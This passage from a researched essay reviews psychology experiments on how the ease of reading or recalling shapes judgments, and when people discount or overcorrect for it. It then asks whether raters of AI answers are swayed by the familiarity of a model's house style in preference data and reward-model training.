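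In the third study, the researchers told 103 students that a national survey had found the recall task either easy or difficult. Some students learned this before trying to recall the features and others afterwards. Students who knew in advance that the task was difficult were more willing to buy or recommend the computer after recalling eight features (5.95) than after recalling two (4.35). For students who learned it afterwards, the original pattern remained, with ratings of 4.78 after eight features and 5.61 after two. The difficulty apparently still lowered their ratings of the computer, even though they now had a good explanation for it.

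The fourth study, with 97 students, tested whether discounting takes effort. This time everyone had to recall either 4 or 12 features. Some did so while an episode of the television quiz show *The Weakest Link* played. Even though they knew in advance that the task was difficult, these students rated the computer lower after recalling 12 features (2.47) than after recalling 4 (3.43). Students who had the same information but no television rated it higher after recalling 12 (3.38) than after recalling 4 (2.38).

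Menon and Raghubir conclude that people use ease automatically but need attention to discount it, and that an explanation has little effect once they have felt the ease and used it. If they are right, it would be hard to correct readers' opinions after the fact. They also mention a follow-up in which they gave background music as the explanation and got similar results.

Part of the pattern has nothing to do with discounting. Students who recalled only two features found the task fairly easy, so they had little difficulty to explain away. Yet in the third study they rated the computer much lower when they knew in advance that others had found the task difficult. Menon and Raghubir suggest that these students took other people's difficulty as a bad sign about the computer. Their lower ratings make the reversal look larger than discounting alone would. The ratings after eight features are a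 better test of discounting, and they also suggest that an explanation works better when it comes early. The evidence about distraction is weaker because each group had only about 16 students.

The claim that people cannot discount a feeling they have already had is also too general. In the weather study, students were in a bad mood before the interviewer called, but a question about the weather still changed their answers. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, students saw the ads before they heard anything about the music, although they saw the Pretec ad again when they rated it. Whether people have already drawn a conclusion from the feeling may matter more. A student who struggles to remember the advantages of a computer may immediately decide that it is nothing special, and not reconsider when the difficulty turns out to have another cause.

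Motivation may also play a part. The students had little reason to get the answer right, so they may have stopped thinking once they had enough information to give one. Menon and Raghubir suggest that people who care more about the judgment might still correct it after a late explanation. But Schwarz, Sanna and colleagues point out that extra effort improves judgment only when people already have a suitable strategy. Someone who wants to be accurate but doesn't know that ease can mislead them may apply the wrong method more carefully.

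### What makes an explanation work

An explanation seems most likely to work when it names the feeling, attributes it to a believable cause that people consider irrelevant, and comes before they have formed an opinion. Naming the feeling matters because a general warning that something might be influencing people's judgments, like the one Fang and colleagues used, does not tell them what to correct. The evidence on timing is weaker, since it comes mainly from Menon and Raghubir's work on remembering the features of a computer, and the same limits may not apply to reading.

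What people expect may matter too. In two experiments described in *When and why is ease of retrieval informative?*, people based their judgments on what they remembered when remembering was as easy as they had expected. When it was easier or harder than expected, they relied on the ease or difficulty itself, especially if the task could not explain the difference. This supports the surprise account, at least for memory. It also means that people who know in advance how easy something will be may not need an explanation for the ease.

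For the same reason, when the effect of ease disappears, researchers should be careful about concluding that people have discounted the ease. Yahalom and Schul (2016) report changes in the effects of ease of recall that they could not explain by misattribution or distraction. They think that whether ease matters also depends on how people see the background to a judgment.

In most of these experiments, the researchers supplied the explanation and drew attention to it shortly before the judgment. In the 1991 study, the women listened to the music for 30 seconds and rated it before they began, so that they would keep it in mind. Outside the laboratory, people would usually have to notice the ease themselves, think of a cause and decide that it was irrelevant.

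Readers who try to correct for ease would also find it hard to check whether they had succeeded. Menon and Raghubir asked students how much the information about other people's difficulty had affected them, and the answers were almost unrelated to how they rated the computer (a correlation of −.04). Menon and Raghubir caution that such answers may be inaccurate and do not prove that people are unaware of using ease. But if people cannot tell what influenced them, asking them whether they have corrected for ease will not reveal much.

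## Why judgments sometimes swing the other way

Explanations about music or printed letters usually just removed the effect of ease. In a few other experiments, people overcorrected and judged something easy less favorably than something harder.

In *Spontaneous Discounting of Availability in Frequency Judgment Tasks* (2004), Daniel Oppenheimer found that participants tended to rate famous surnames such as Clinton as less common than names such as Callaway. People usually estimate how common a name is by how easily it comes to mind, which should make them overestimate Clinton, since it comes to mind easily because a president had that name. In a second experiment, people discounted the ease with which their own surname came to mind. In a third, participants judged how common various letters are, and a reminder of another possible cause was enough to make them discount how easily they thought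 of their own initials.

Oppenheimer calls this discounting spontaneous because the participants worked out for themselves why some names came to mind so easily. In the music studies, the experimenter gave them the explanation. Spontaneous discounting is closer to what happens in ordinary reading, and participants have less chance to guess what the researcher wants. But it is harder to identify, because the researcher has to infer from the ratings what people were thinking.

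The surname result need not involve overcorrection. Someone who sets the president aside may try to think of other Clintons, fail, and conclude that the name is rare. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) explain the reversal in the assertiveness study similarly, saying that women who blamed the music for their difficulty relied on the number of examples they had recalled. Overcorrection is easier to show when the content stays the same and only the ease changes.

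### Hard fonts and faint print

Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, did this with personal statements by applicants to a graduate programme in English. In one experiment, 51 Stanford students read the same 163-word statement in either Times New Roman or Juice ITC, an italic decorative font that is harder to read, then rated the author's intelligence from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.50 with Times New Roman and 4.04 with Juice ITC.

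Readers can infer something about a person from the font that person chose. To keep students from judging the author this way, Oppenheimer used the same font for the instructions and rating scales, so that they would think the experimenter had chosen it. Five students he interviewed afterwards confirmed that they had thought so. The students could see that the font made the text hard to read, which had nothing to do with the author, but as a group they still gave the author lower ratings.

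For the next experiment, Oppenheimer waited until the department's printer was low on toner, then used it to print half of the questionnaires. The text came out pale and streaky, and anyone who had used a printer could see why. The 27 students decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence, which gave a score from −7 (certain rejection) to 7 (certain admission). The average was −1.8 for the normal print and 2.0 for the faint print. Students also rated the author as more intelligent when the print was faint (5.0, compared with 4.0). Oppenheimer concluded that they had noticed the low toner, tried not to let it influence them and overcompensated.

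The evidence for this contrast is uncertain. Each group in the toner experiment had only 13 or 14 students, and a rough calculation from the published statistics puts the true difference in admission scores between 0.2 and 7.4 points. The font result is also weak, because it is significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in one direction.

The experiments also used different essays. Oppenheimer used the best of six essays from an earlier study for the font experiment, and picked one of the six at random for the toner experiment. No group of students rated the same essay in all three kinds of print, so the choice of essay may explain part of the contrast. In the earlier study, the average admission scores of the six essays ranged from −3.1 to 1.8, counting both the original versions and versions with needlessly long words. At face value, faint print made a mediocre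 essay more attractive than the best of the six had been, which is a surprisingly large effect for low toner.

The faint print may have made students read more carefully, but that does not explain Oppenheimer's results well. *Is less readable liked better?* describes an experiment in which Hyunjin Song and Norbert Schwarz asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people answer without noticing that it should be Noah, but more of them noticed when the question was in a hard font. In Oppenheimer's study, careful reading should have helped the excellent essay in the hard font, but its author's rating fell. Careful reading should also have exposed the faults of the essay that scored −1.8 in normal print, and that essay gained instead.

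There is also reason to doubt that hard-to-read print generally improves reading. *Can Intrinsic and Extrinsic Metacognitive Cues Shield Against Distraction in Problem Solving?* lists several studies that failed to find or replicate such benefits. In *Demotivated, but still attentive*, people read a 2,780-word German science article in one of three fonts, the hardest being a pale, italic script. The font did not affect comprehension or mind wandering, but the harder text lowered readers' motivation, which is unlikely to make them judge an applicant more generously.

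Two other explanations are harder to dismiss. The streaks may have hidden some of the essay's weaknesses, or students may have given the applicant the benefit of the doubt because they could not read every word comfortably. Either way, they would have rated the applicant higher when the essay was faint without correcting for any feeling of difficulty. The students rated only the applicant and did not say how hard the essay was to read.

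### Robins, penguins and toner

Oppenheimer and Frank (2007), in *A rose in any other font would not smell as sweet*, repeated the comparison with judgments of how typical something is of its category. People process typical members of a category, such as robins among birds, more easily than unusual ones, such as penguins. Ease is therefore a reasonable clue to typicality, and print that is hard to read should distort the judgment.

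Students rated 60 words, 15 in each of four categories, for how well they fitted the category. The same words and the same normal print appeared in both experiments:

| Experiment | Students | Normal print | Harder print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard font | 71 | 6.26 | 6.11 |
| Low toner | 164 | 6.12 | 6.27 |

On a scale from 1 to 9, the hard-to-read font lowered ratings by 0.15 points and the low toner raised them by the same amount. Oppenheimer and Frank argue that this rules out mood as an explanation. If hard-to-read print merely annoyed people and made them harsher, faint print should have lowered the ratings too.

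However, these effects are so small that ordinary differences between groups of students could produce the whole pattern. The normal-print groups in the two experiments did the same task with the same materials, but their average ratings differed by 0.14 points, almost as much as the supposed effects. Students who read the hard font gave nearly the same ratings as students who read normal print in the other experiment (6.11 and 6.12), and the two remaining groups also nearly matched (6.26 and 6.27).

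The statistical test does little to rule out this possibility, because it compared words instead of people. If one group happened to include a few generous raters, most of the 60 words would score higher, and the test would treat each word as separate evidence. The paper also gives the same test result for both experiments, *t*(59) = 2.00, which corresponds to a p-value of about .05, not the values of about .01 printed beside it.

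Oppenheimer and Frank addressed the problem for the hard font in a final experiment, in which 39 students rated the words twice, a week apart, once in each font. Their ratings averaged 0.46 points higher with the easy font, and the difference was reliable when the researchers compared each student's two sets of ratings. The researchers did not run the same check with low toner. So there is good evidence that hard fonts lower these ratings, but much weaker evidence that visibly faint print raises them.

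### How much discounting is reasonable

Kelley's principle doesn't specify how much people should discount. Readers can use probability theory to calculate the amount if they know how often each cause occurs and how strongly it affects ease of processing.

Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all texts are well written and half are in a style the reader knows well. Suppose also that these qualities are independent, so that a familiar style is neither more nor less likely to be well written. The chance that a text feels easy is then:

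| | Familiar style | Unfamiliar style |
|---|---|---|
| Good writing | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Poor writing | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Out of 400 texts, 100 fall into each cell of the table. The reader finds 240 of them easy (90 + 70 + 70 + 10), and 160 of those are well written. So when a text feels easy, the chance that it is well written rises from 0.5 to 160/240, or 0.667.

The reader then realises that the style is familiar. This leaves the 160 easy texts in the left-hand column, of which 90 are well written, so the chance that the text is well written falls to 90/160, or 0.563. In this case of rational discounting, the reader trusts the ease less than before, but it still counts slightly in the text's favour because good writing makes even a familiar style easier to read. If the style had turned out to be unfamiliar, the chance would have risen to 70/80, or 0.875, which is augmentation.

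Different numbers would change the amount of discounting, but the chance that the writing is good could not fall below 0.5 as long as the two qualities are independent and good writing never makes a text harder to read. If a familiar style made every text easy, whether it was good or bad, ease would be no evidence about the writing, and the chance would return to exactly 0.5.

A reader can end up below 0.5 either by overcorrecting or by believing that the style itself goes with poor writing. If a reader thinks only 40% of texts in the familiar style are good, then out of 200 such texts, 80 are good and 120 are poor, and the reader will find 72 of the good ones and 84 of the poor ones easy. An easy text in this style then has a 72/156, or 0.462, chance of being good. This reader has weighed the ease correctly, and the low figure comes from the belief about the style. Schwarz's lay theories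 could work the same way if a reader associates a certain kind of easy prose with careless authors.

A low rating alone cannot show that a reader has overcorrected, because the reader may simply look down on the style. Asking readers what they think of the style before they read anything would help, as would including texts in the same style that are hard to read. Readers who look down on the style should mark the hard texts down too, while readers who are only correcting for ease should not, because those texts aren't easy to read.

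Khemlani and Oppenheimer (2010), in *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another*, similarly distinguish belief in a cause returning to its starting level from belief falling below it. They describe work by Michael Morris and Richard Larrick, who identified four things that determine how much discounting is justified: how common each cause is, how reliably it produces the effect, whether the causes tend to occur together, and how many causes there are. The reader who thinks the familiar style is usually bad differs from the first reader only on whether the causes tend to occur together.

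According to Khemlani and Oppenheimer, researchers disagree about whether people generally discount too much, too little or about the right amount. Some apparent discounting comes from the questionnaire. If a single scale runs from a person's character to the situation, participants can't give more weight to the situation without giving less to character. Khemlani and Oppenheimer also describe a theory in which people can hold only one cause in mind at a time, so a new cause replaces the old one. This could explain why a reader ignores the ease completely and goes back to 0.5, but not why anyone would go lower.

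The toner experiment reverses the problem, since students had to explain difficulty instead of ease. Suppose an essay is 70% likely to be difficult to read if it is either weak or faintly printed, 90% likely if it is both, and 10% likely if it is neither. A difficult essay then has a 0.333 chance of being good. When the reader notices the faint print, that chance rises to 0.438, which is still below 0.5. Allowing for the toner should therefore make a reader less harsh about a difficult essay, but it gives no reason to prefer that essay to one in clear print.

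It is also implausible that students believed better applicants come with fainter print, because the whole questionnaire was faint. But a careful reader might still have favoured the faint essay. A student who expected a struggle and then followed the essay without much trouble could reasonably credit the writer, just as the donor who had lost her job gets more credit for her gift. Oppenheimer's students may have augmented the ease they felt instead of overcorrecting for difficulty. To tell these explanations apart, he would have needed to ask them how hard they expected the essay to be and how hard they found it.

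### Correcting by guesswork

Readers who want to correct a judgment can't look up how far something has influenced them, so they have to guess. In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke reviewed attempts to make people aware of such influences. According to a passage in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias*, they found that awareness removed the bias in some studies, led people to correct too little or too much in others, and sometimes changed nothing.

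Some of the reviewed studies concerned priming, in which an earlier task brings an idea to mind. People who have just been thinking about kindness usually rate a stranger as kinder. But when they realise that the task put the idea in their heads, they often rate the stranger as less kind than they otherwise would. They seem to know which way to correct but not by how much.

Duane Wegener and Richard Petty developed the flexible correction model to explain such results. According to *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (Petty, Wegener and White, 1998), people must first be willing and able to look for a bias, and then find a possible source of one. To correct their judgment, they also need a theory of the bias's direction and strength, and the motivation and ability to adjust for it. They adjust for the bias they believe they have, which may be larger or smaller than the real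 one.

Suppose faint print lowers a reader's opinion of an author by half a point, about as much as the hard font did. A reader who guesses half a point and adds it back will correct the rating exactly. One who guesses 0.2 points will still be too harsh, and one who guesses 1.5 will be a full point too generous, which is the size of the swing in the toner experiment. A reader who thinks the faint print made them too lenient will lower the rating further and increase the error.

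Petty and colleagues tested the model with a speaker whom students at Ohio State University either liked or disliked. In an interview, the speaker either praised Ohio State at the expense of its rival, the University of Michigan, or did the opposite. Students then read the speaker's case for making final-year students pass a comprehensive exam. Before asking for the students' opinions, the researchers warned some of them not to let their feelings about the speaker influence their answers.

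In the first experiment, with 120 students, those who had no warning favoured the exam more when they liked the speaker. Their average opinion on a standardised scale was 0.18 with the liked speaker and −0.35 with the disliked one. Among warned students, the averages were −0.07 and 0.23, so the liked speaker's advantage slightly reversed. The warning did not change how much students preferred strong arguments to weak ones, which suggests that they adjusted their answers without studying the arguments more closely.

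The second experiment is a better test of whether people correct for a bias they only imagine. The researchers encouraged some of the 56 students to read carefully by saying that the exam might start the following year. They told the others it was ten years away and gave them a seven-digit number to remember. Without a warning, the distracted students were much more favourable when the message came from the liked speaker (12.14 on a scale from −16 to 16) than from the disliked one (6.00), while the careful readers showed almost no bias (9.00 and 8.43).

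The warning had a similar effect on both groups. Careful readers corrected for a bias they did not have, and the disliked speaker became more persuasive than the liked one. Across both groups, support for the exam after a warning averaged 11.64 with the disliked speaker and 9.29 with the liked one.

This is what the model predicts, but the 56 students were split into eight groups, so each average comes from about seven people. Petty and colleagues had planned a longer experiment. Halfway through, Michigan beat a previously undefeated Ohio State football team, and the researchers analysed the later sessions separately. The warning had no effect on students who took part after the defeat, and these students also reported trying less hard to ignore their feelings. Petty and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that people may not correct for a strong feeling that seems justified, but they did not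 design the experiment to test this.

*Overcorrection* describes a hiring study that is a closer parallel to the faint essay. Participants compared two job candidates. One had two positive letters of recommendation. The other also had a negative letter, which later turned out to be irrelevant. Participants should then have rated the candidates equally, but they preferred the one who had received the negative letter. They apparently overcompensated for the letter, as the students may have done for the toner.

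These studies make overcorrection a credible explanation for the toner result. But their participants knew exactly what to ignore, either an irritating speaker or a useless letter, while a reader's feeling of ease or difficulty is much vaguer.

### When a cause is obvious enough

Students who read the faint print apparently discounted the difficulty, but those who read the hard font did not, even though they apparently knew that the experimenter had chosen it. This is possibly because people recognise low toner as a fault that makes reading harder, while an odd font may look like a matter of taste. That would fit Shaklee and Fischhoff's finding that people hardly discount one cause merely because another is present.

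Oppenheimer writes that there is no fixed threshold for how obvious a cause must be before people discount. People under time pressure need a much more noticeable cause, and people determined to think a judgment through need a less noticeable one. He based this on work with Benoît Monin. Khemlani and Oppenheimer report that in the version he and Monin published in 2009, discounting disappeared when people had to keep something else in mind. Menon and Raghubir's students likewise kept relying on difficulty while the television was on.

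Caring about the judgment also seems to help. Raghubir and Menon (2005) list personal relevance as one condition under which people stop relying on how easily they remember something. But people can think hard about a question without looking for sources of bias. In Petty and colleagues' second experiment, careful readers reported trying no harder than distracted ones to ignore their feelings about the speaker.

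*The smell of bias* reports three studies, with 333 students in total, that bear on how noticeable a cause must be before people correct for it. Students always corrected when the researchers told them that something was biasing them and asked them to correct for it. When asked to correct only if they felt there might be a bias, they did so when its source was conspicuous but not when it was subtle. The finding is plausible but deserves little weight, because one of the researchers, Diederik Stapel, later had dozens of papers retracted for fabricated data.

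A more basic problem is that researchers have mostly used the ratings themselves to infer whether the cause of the difficulty was obvious. If ratings fall, they can say that readers missed the cause, and if ratings rise, that it was obvious. Tam made the same objection to the surprise account of memory. Researchers could test the idea better by printing one essay at several levels of faintness and asking some readers, before they rate it, why it is hard to read. If Oppenheimer is right, ratings should fall when the print is slightly faint, then rise when it is faint enough for readers to see that the printer is the cause.

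## Whether raters can recognise a model's house style

Readers can see that a page was printed with low toner, but nothing on the page shows that a text is easy to read because it resembles hundreds of others. People who rate AI answers may often face this problem, because each model has a house style, a set of patterns in vocabulary, phrasing, structure and formatting that becomes familiar to anyone who reads enough of its answers.

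### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Developers use raters' choices between two answers to the same prompt to train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, describe the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

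If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point more, it is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs.

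This process doesn't record why a rater chose an answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from a dataset that developers use to train reward models. When only one of the two answers was structured, for example as a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. The structure may have made those answers more useful or just easier to skim, but in either case the reward model learns to score structured answers higher.

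Even a small bias in the training data can have a large effect on a reward model. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed every example containing a list from a training set, then added pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the other did not. A reward model trained without these pairs favoured lists 51% of the time, compared with 77.5% when the pairs made up 0.7% of the data. Language models can exploit such a bias during training because adding a list is easier than improving the content.

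### The evidence for typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that typicality bias is widespread in preference data, and explain it partly by mere exposure and ease of processing. They write the reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* as:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how useful the answer is, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. π_ref is the probability that a base model would produce the answer. A base model has been trained to predict text but not yet trained to be an assistant, so its probabilities roughly measure how typical a text is. The weight α sets how much typicality counts. If α is above zero, the more typical of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward.

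To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They paired answers to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings, which gave 6,874 pairs. They calculated each answer's average log probability per token (a word or part of a word) under two base models, and tested whether the more probable answer tended to be rated more helpful.

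More typical answers were more likely to win. *Verbalized Sampling* reports an α of 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer's chance of winning rose by 17 to 19 percentage points, from roughly 41% to 59%, when it went from one standard deviation less typical than its rival to one standard deviation more typical. The estimates of α were slightly lower, at 0.46 and 0.49, when the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness statistically.

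This is good evidence that raters favoured typical answers, but it doesn't show that ease of reading was the reason. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, completeness or relevance. If base models assign higher probabilities to clear answers, raters may have chosen typical answers because they were better.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used a method that could help separate these explanations. They had a language model rewrite answers to increase one feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness, while changing as little else as possible. Averaged over five features, people slightly disfavoured the answers with more of the feature (a correlation of −0.12), even though lists and jargon had been more common in the training data's chosen answers than in the rejected ones. To test typicality in a similar way, researchers could show raters the same answer in more and less typical wording.

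Text probability is also a poor measure of how easy people find a text to read. Legal boilerplate is highly predictable to a model that has processed thousands of contracts, but most people find it hard to read. A model's house style may likewise be predictable to a model but hard for people to read. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, cite a finding by Clark and others that leading models from different companies share a dense style that is harder for people to read. Zhang and colleagues' analysis used only ratings and text probabilities, so it cannot show how easy the raters found each answer to read or why they preferred some answers to others.

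A second check in *Verbalized Sampling* is weaker. The researchers took 2,500 pairs from each of four datasets and counted how often five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability. The models did so in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, where chance would be 50%. But this check did not control for correctness, and in one dataset GPT-4, rather than people, had chosen the preferred answers.

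### How a preference for typical text could narrow a model's writing

The formula also predicts that, when several answers are equally useful, typicality bias makes training raise their original probabilities to the power γ = 1 + α/β and rescale them to add up to 1. β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. For example, if a base model told three equally good jokes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a γ of 2 would change these to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, making the most typical joke more likely and the other two less likely.

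The estimated α can't be used directly in this formula, because it comes from averages per token and the formula uses the probability of a whole answer. If β is 0.1, an α of 0.57 appears to give a γ of 6.7. But for a 200-token answer, the same preference corresponds to a whole-answer α of 0.57/200, which gives a γ of about 1.03. Typicality bias may still reduce variety, since small differences per token add up over a long answer, but much less than the unadjusted figure suggests.

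More ratings would not necessarily help. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that a reward model that perfectly reproduced raters' preferences would also reproduce their typicality bias. But the paper also reports that training on example answers can make a model's writing too varied rather than less varied, depending on the model and the data.

Models can also learn predictable writing from example answers, not only from preference data. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two families of small models through training as they wrote stories for ten prompts, and measured how predictable the stories were to the other family's base model. In one family, stories became 24.9% less surprising per token after the model learned to imitate example answers, and were still 24.0% less surprising after it learned from preferences.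 In the other, the figures were 9.2% and 7.0%. Almost all the predictability gained by this measure therefore came from the examples.

Preference training made the stories more predictable to the fully trained model of the same family. Part of the increase came from a style that both families shared, but some of it was particular to each family. This suggests that preference training strengthens a house style, at least in these two families.

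### What makes a model's text recognisable

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes four kinds of phrasing that models overuse: character names, sensory clichés, intensifiers and formulaic constructions. Different models share some of these habits. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found the name Emily or Sarah in 63.3% of articles by GPT-4o and 70% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

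There are also consistent differences between models. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 answers from each of five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each and tested it on the rest. It named the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers then altered the answers to find out which parts of the style gave the models away:

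| Text given to the classifier | Correct model named |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation or formatting | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the words replaced | 73.1% |
| Paraphrases by another model | 91.4% |
| Chinese translations | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |

Word choice is evidently a large part of a house style, since the classifier did well even when the words were shuffled. GPT-4o often used "certainly" and "overall", for example, while Claude preferred "according to" and "based on". But the style also includes what a model chooses to say and how much detail it gives, which would explain why paraphrasing and translation made little difference.

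Desai and colleagues tested newer models without training a classifier. They had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked other models who had written each text, without giving them a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 20% of texts from the other eight. It rarely identified the exact model, and never did so for the 24 models released in 2026.

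The explanations that accompanied these answers describe each company's style. GPT models hedge their claims and often use aphorisms. Claude models use dry wit, treat opposing views charitably and end quietly. Gemini models pile up adjectives and clichés, and their news articles contain invented quotes. Punctuation also differs. For instance, Claude models put spaces around dashes, and GPT models leave out the comma before "and" in a list.

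Text in a familiar style can still come from a different model. The three best detectors attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues think this may be because the models' developers trained them on Claude's output. Sun and colleagues showed that such training can make models harder to tell apart. Their classifier distinguished two small models 96.5% of the time, but only 59.8% after both were trained on the same ChatGPT dialogues.

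These studies show that the text contains enough clues to identify many models, but not that a person would notice them. Sun and colleagues' classifier learned from thousands of answers labelled by model, while raters may read just as many without ever learning which model wrote them.

### How well people spot AI text

Most people are poor at telling AI text from human writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged self-descriptions and were right only 50–52% of the time. In another study, training people to recognise text by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, raised accuracy only to about 55%. Readers judging poems did slightly worse than chance (46.6%), yet rated the AI poems higher than the human ones for rhythm and beauty.

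Professional experience with a type of text does not always help people tell whether a model wrote it. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a study in which academic peer reviewers did not classify abstracts significantly better than chance. It also describes research in which people relied on misleading clues, such as personal pronouns, which they took as a sign of a human author.

*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about news. In the study, 1,054 people rated short texts on a scale from certainly machine to certainly human, and there was almost no difference between their ratings of the two kinds. But about 98% of the texts came from AI models, so there was very little human writing for comparison. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. It reports 2,318 judgments but says that each person judged at least five texts, which would make at least 5,270.

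Some people do much better. Russell and colleagues hired nine native English speakers to read nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words and say whether a person or an AI wrote each one. For every human article, the researchers had a model write another with the same title, subtitle and approximate length. All nine judged a first set of 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. Five of the nine often used AI for writing tasks, and the other four used it only for other purposes or not at all.

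The four raters who did not use AI for writing correctly identified 56.7% of the AI articles but wrongly flagged about half of the human ones. They were still confident, averaging 4.03 on a five-point scale. The five frequent users identified 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones, although nobody had trained them or told them which answers were right.

The frequent users then judged four more sets of 60 articles, which included text by other models, paraphrased text and text that a model had written to avoid detection. Across all five sets, the majority verdict of the five users was wrong for only one of the 300 articles, but individual results varied more. One frequent user caught 93.3% of the paraphrased GPT-4o articles but only 16.7% of those by o1-pro, a newer model, and none of those written to avoid detection. This person had taken contractions and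 slang as signs of a human writer.

The frequent users mentioned vocabulary in 53.1% of their explanations and sentence structure in 35.9%. They also noticed when quotes sounded alike or an article lacked surprises. Much of what they recognised seems to have been a general AI style, because three people who had never used Claude still identified at least 96.7% of its articles. A fourth person, who relied more on typical AI words, identified 80% and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in that set as AI-written.

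The study shows that some readers can recognise AI text very well, but nine people are too few to show how many can. The researchers recruited four of the frequent users because their backgrounds resembled that of one person who had done almost perfectly. All nine knew that they were looking for AI text, which would have made them read more suspiciously than a rater choosing the better answer.

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* examines Amazon reviews in which readers suspect, without being asked, that an AI wrote a book. Its authors do not know how often those readers are right.

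The models in these detection experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may be easier or harder for people to recognise. Desai and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon, a 2026 model, identified 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged about 0.01% of English human texts. AI text therefore still contains clues to its origin, but people may not notice the ones that the model detects.

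### What raters know about the text

Raters differ between datasets. One dataset that *From Lists to Emojis* analyses contains about 55,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare two AI answers and vote for the one they prefer. These voters know both answers come from AI, but the site hides the models' names until they vote. Other datasets rely on hired raters, and *From Lists to Emojis* notes that a small group of them usually stands in for a much larger population of users.

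Raters probably vary a great deal in how much AI text they have read. Someone who visits Chatbot Arena once may compare two answers, while a hired rater may read thousands. Hired raters might therefore become as good at recognising AI text as Russell and colleagues' frequent users. But those users wrote or edited text with AI, which may teach them more about its style than choosing between finished answers does.

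The preference data alone cannot show whether raters recognised a model's house style. *From Lists to Emojis* converts each example to a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, with no information about the rater's experience or what the instructions said about the source.

### From recognising a style to explaining the ease

A rater could notice several different things about an answer, and only some of them would help to explain why it was easy to read:

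| What the rater notices | What the rater might think | Who has tested it |
|---|---|---|
| The text is familiar | "I have read things like this before" | Zhang and colleagues measured typicality, but not whether raters felt it |
| An AI wrote it | "This sounds like a chatbot" | Russell and colleagues and Loth and colleagues, with people |
| A particular model wrote it | "This sounds like Claude" | Sun and colleagues and Desai and colleagues, with AI systems |
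| Familiarity made it easy to read | "This was easy because I have read so much like it" | None of these studies |

A rater can notice any of these without noticing the others. People who read poetry may find an AI poem pleasantly familiar and believe a person wrote it. An editor may identify AI text from an invented quote, even if the prose is hard to follow. Someone who knows Claude's punctuation habits may name the model without thinking about how the text felt to read. A rater who has just read 200 similar answers may realise that practice has made them easy to read, without knowing which model wrote them.

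Only the last of these thoughts gives the rater a reason to discount the ease. To discount it, the rater has to connect it to their own reading history and decide that this history should not count. Knowing that an AI wrote an answer usually doesn't help the rater choose between two answers, because an AI often wrote both. Knowing which model wrote each one may remind the rater of their opinion of that model, but it does not explain why one answer was easier to read.

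Detection studies don't test whether people who recognise a model's style connect it with how easy the text is to read. Russell and colleagues asked people to explain in detail why an article seemed human or artificial, but not why it was easy or difficult to read. A person could score 100% in their experiment and still take the ease of a familiar style as a sign of good writing. To test this, researchers would have to ask raters which answer was easier to read and why. They would also need a comparison group that chose between the same answers without being asked these questions, since the questions themselves could prompt discounting.

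## Whether raters who recognise the style would discount it

No published study appears to test this directly. A direct test would need raters who know a model's style well, a measure of how easy each answer feels, and an explanation for that ease given to only some of the raters. Research from 2025 and 2026 covers parts of this. Several teams have told readers that an AI wrote a text, and others have compared readers with different training or studied reactions to words that models overuse. None told readers that a text felt easy because they had read many others like it.

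### Why raters might discount a familiar style

People who rate AI answers usually know that an AI wrote them, and many will have heard jokes about chatbots' favourite words. They therefore start reading with a possible reason in mind for why the text is easy to process, which people in the studies of print and music often lacked.

They may also have a lay theory that supports discounting. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond "Made with AI"* that polished prose used to be weak evidence of competence because it took education and editing to produce. AI has made polish easy to produce, so it is now little evidence that the writer knows anything. A reader who believes this can treat AI as a sufficient cause of smooth prose, and Shaklee and Fischhoff's participants tended to discount other causes once they had a sufficient one.

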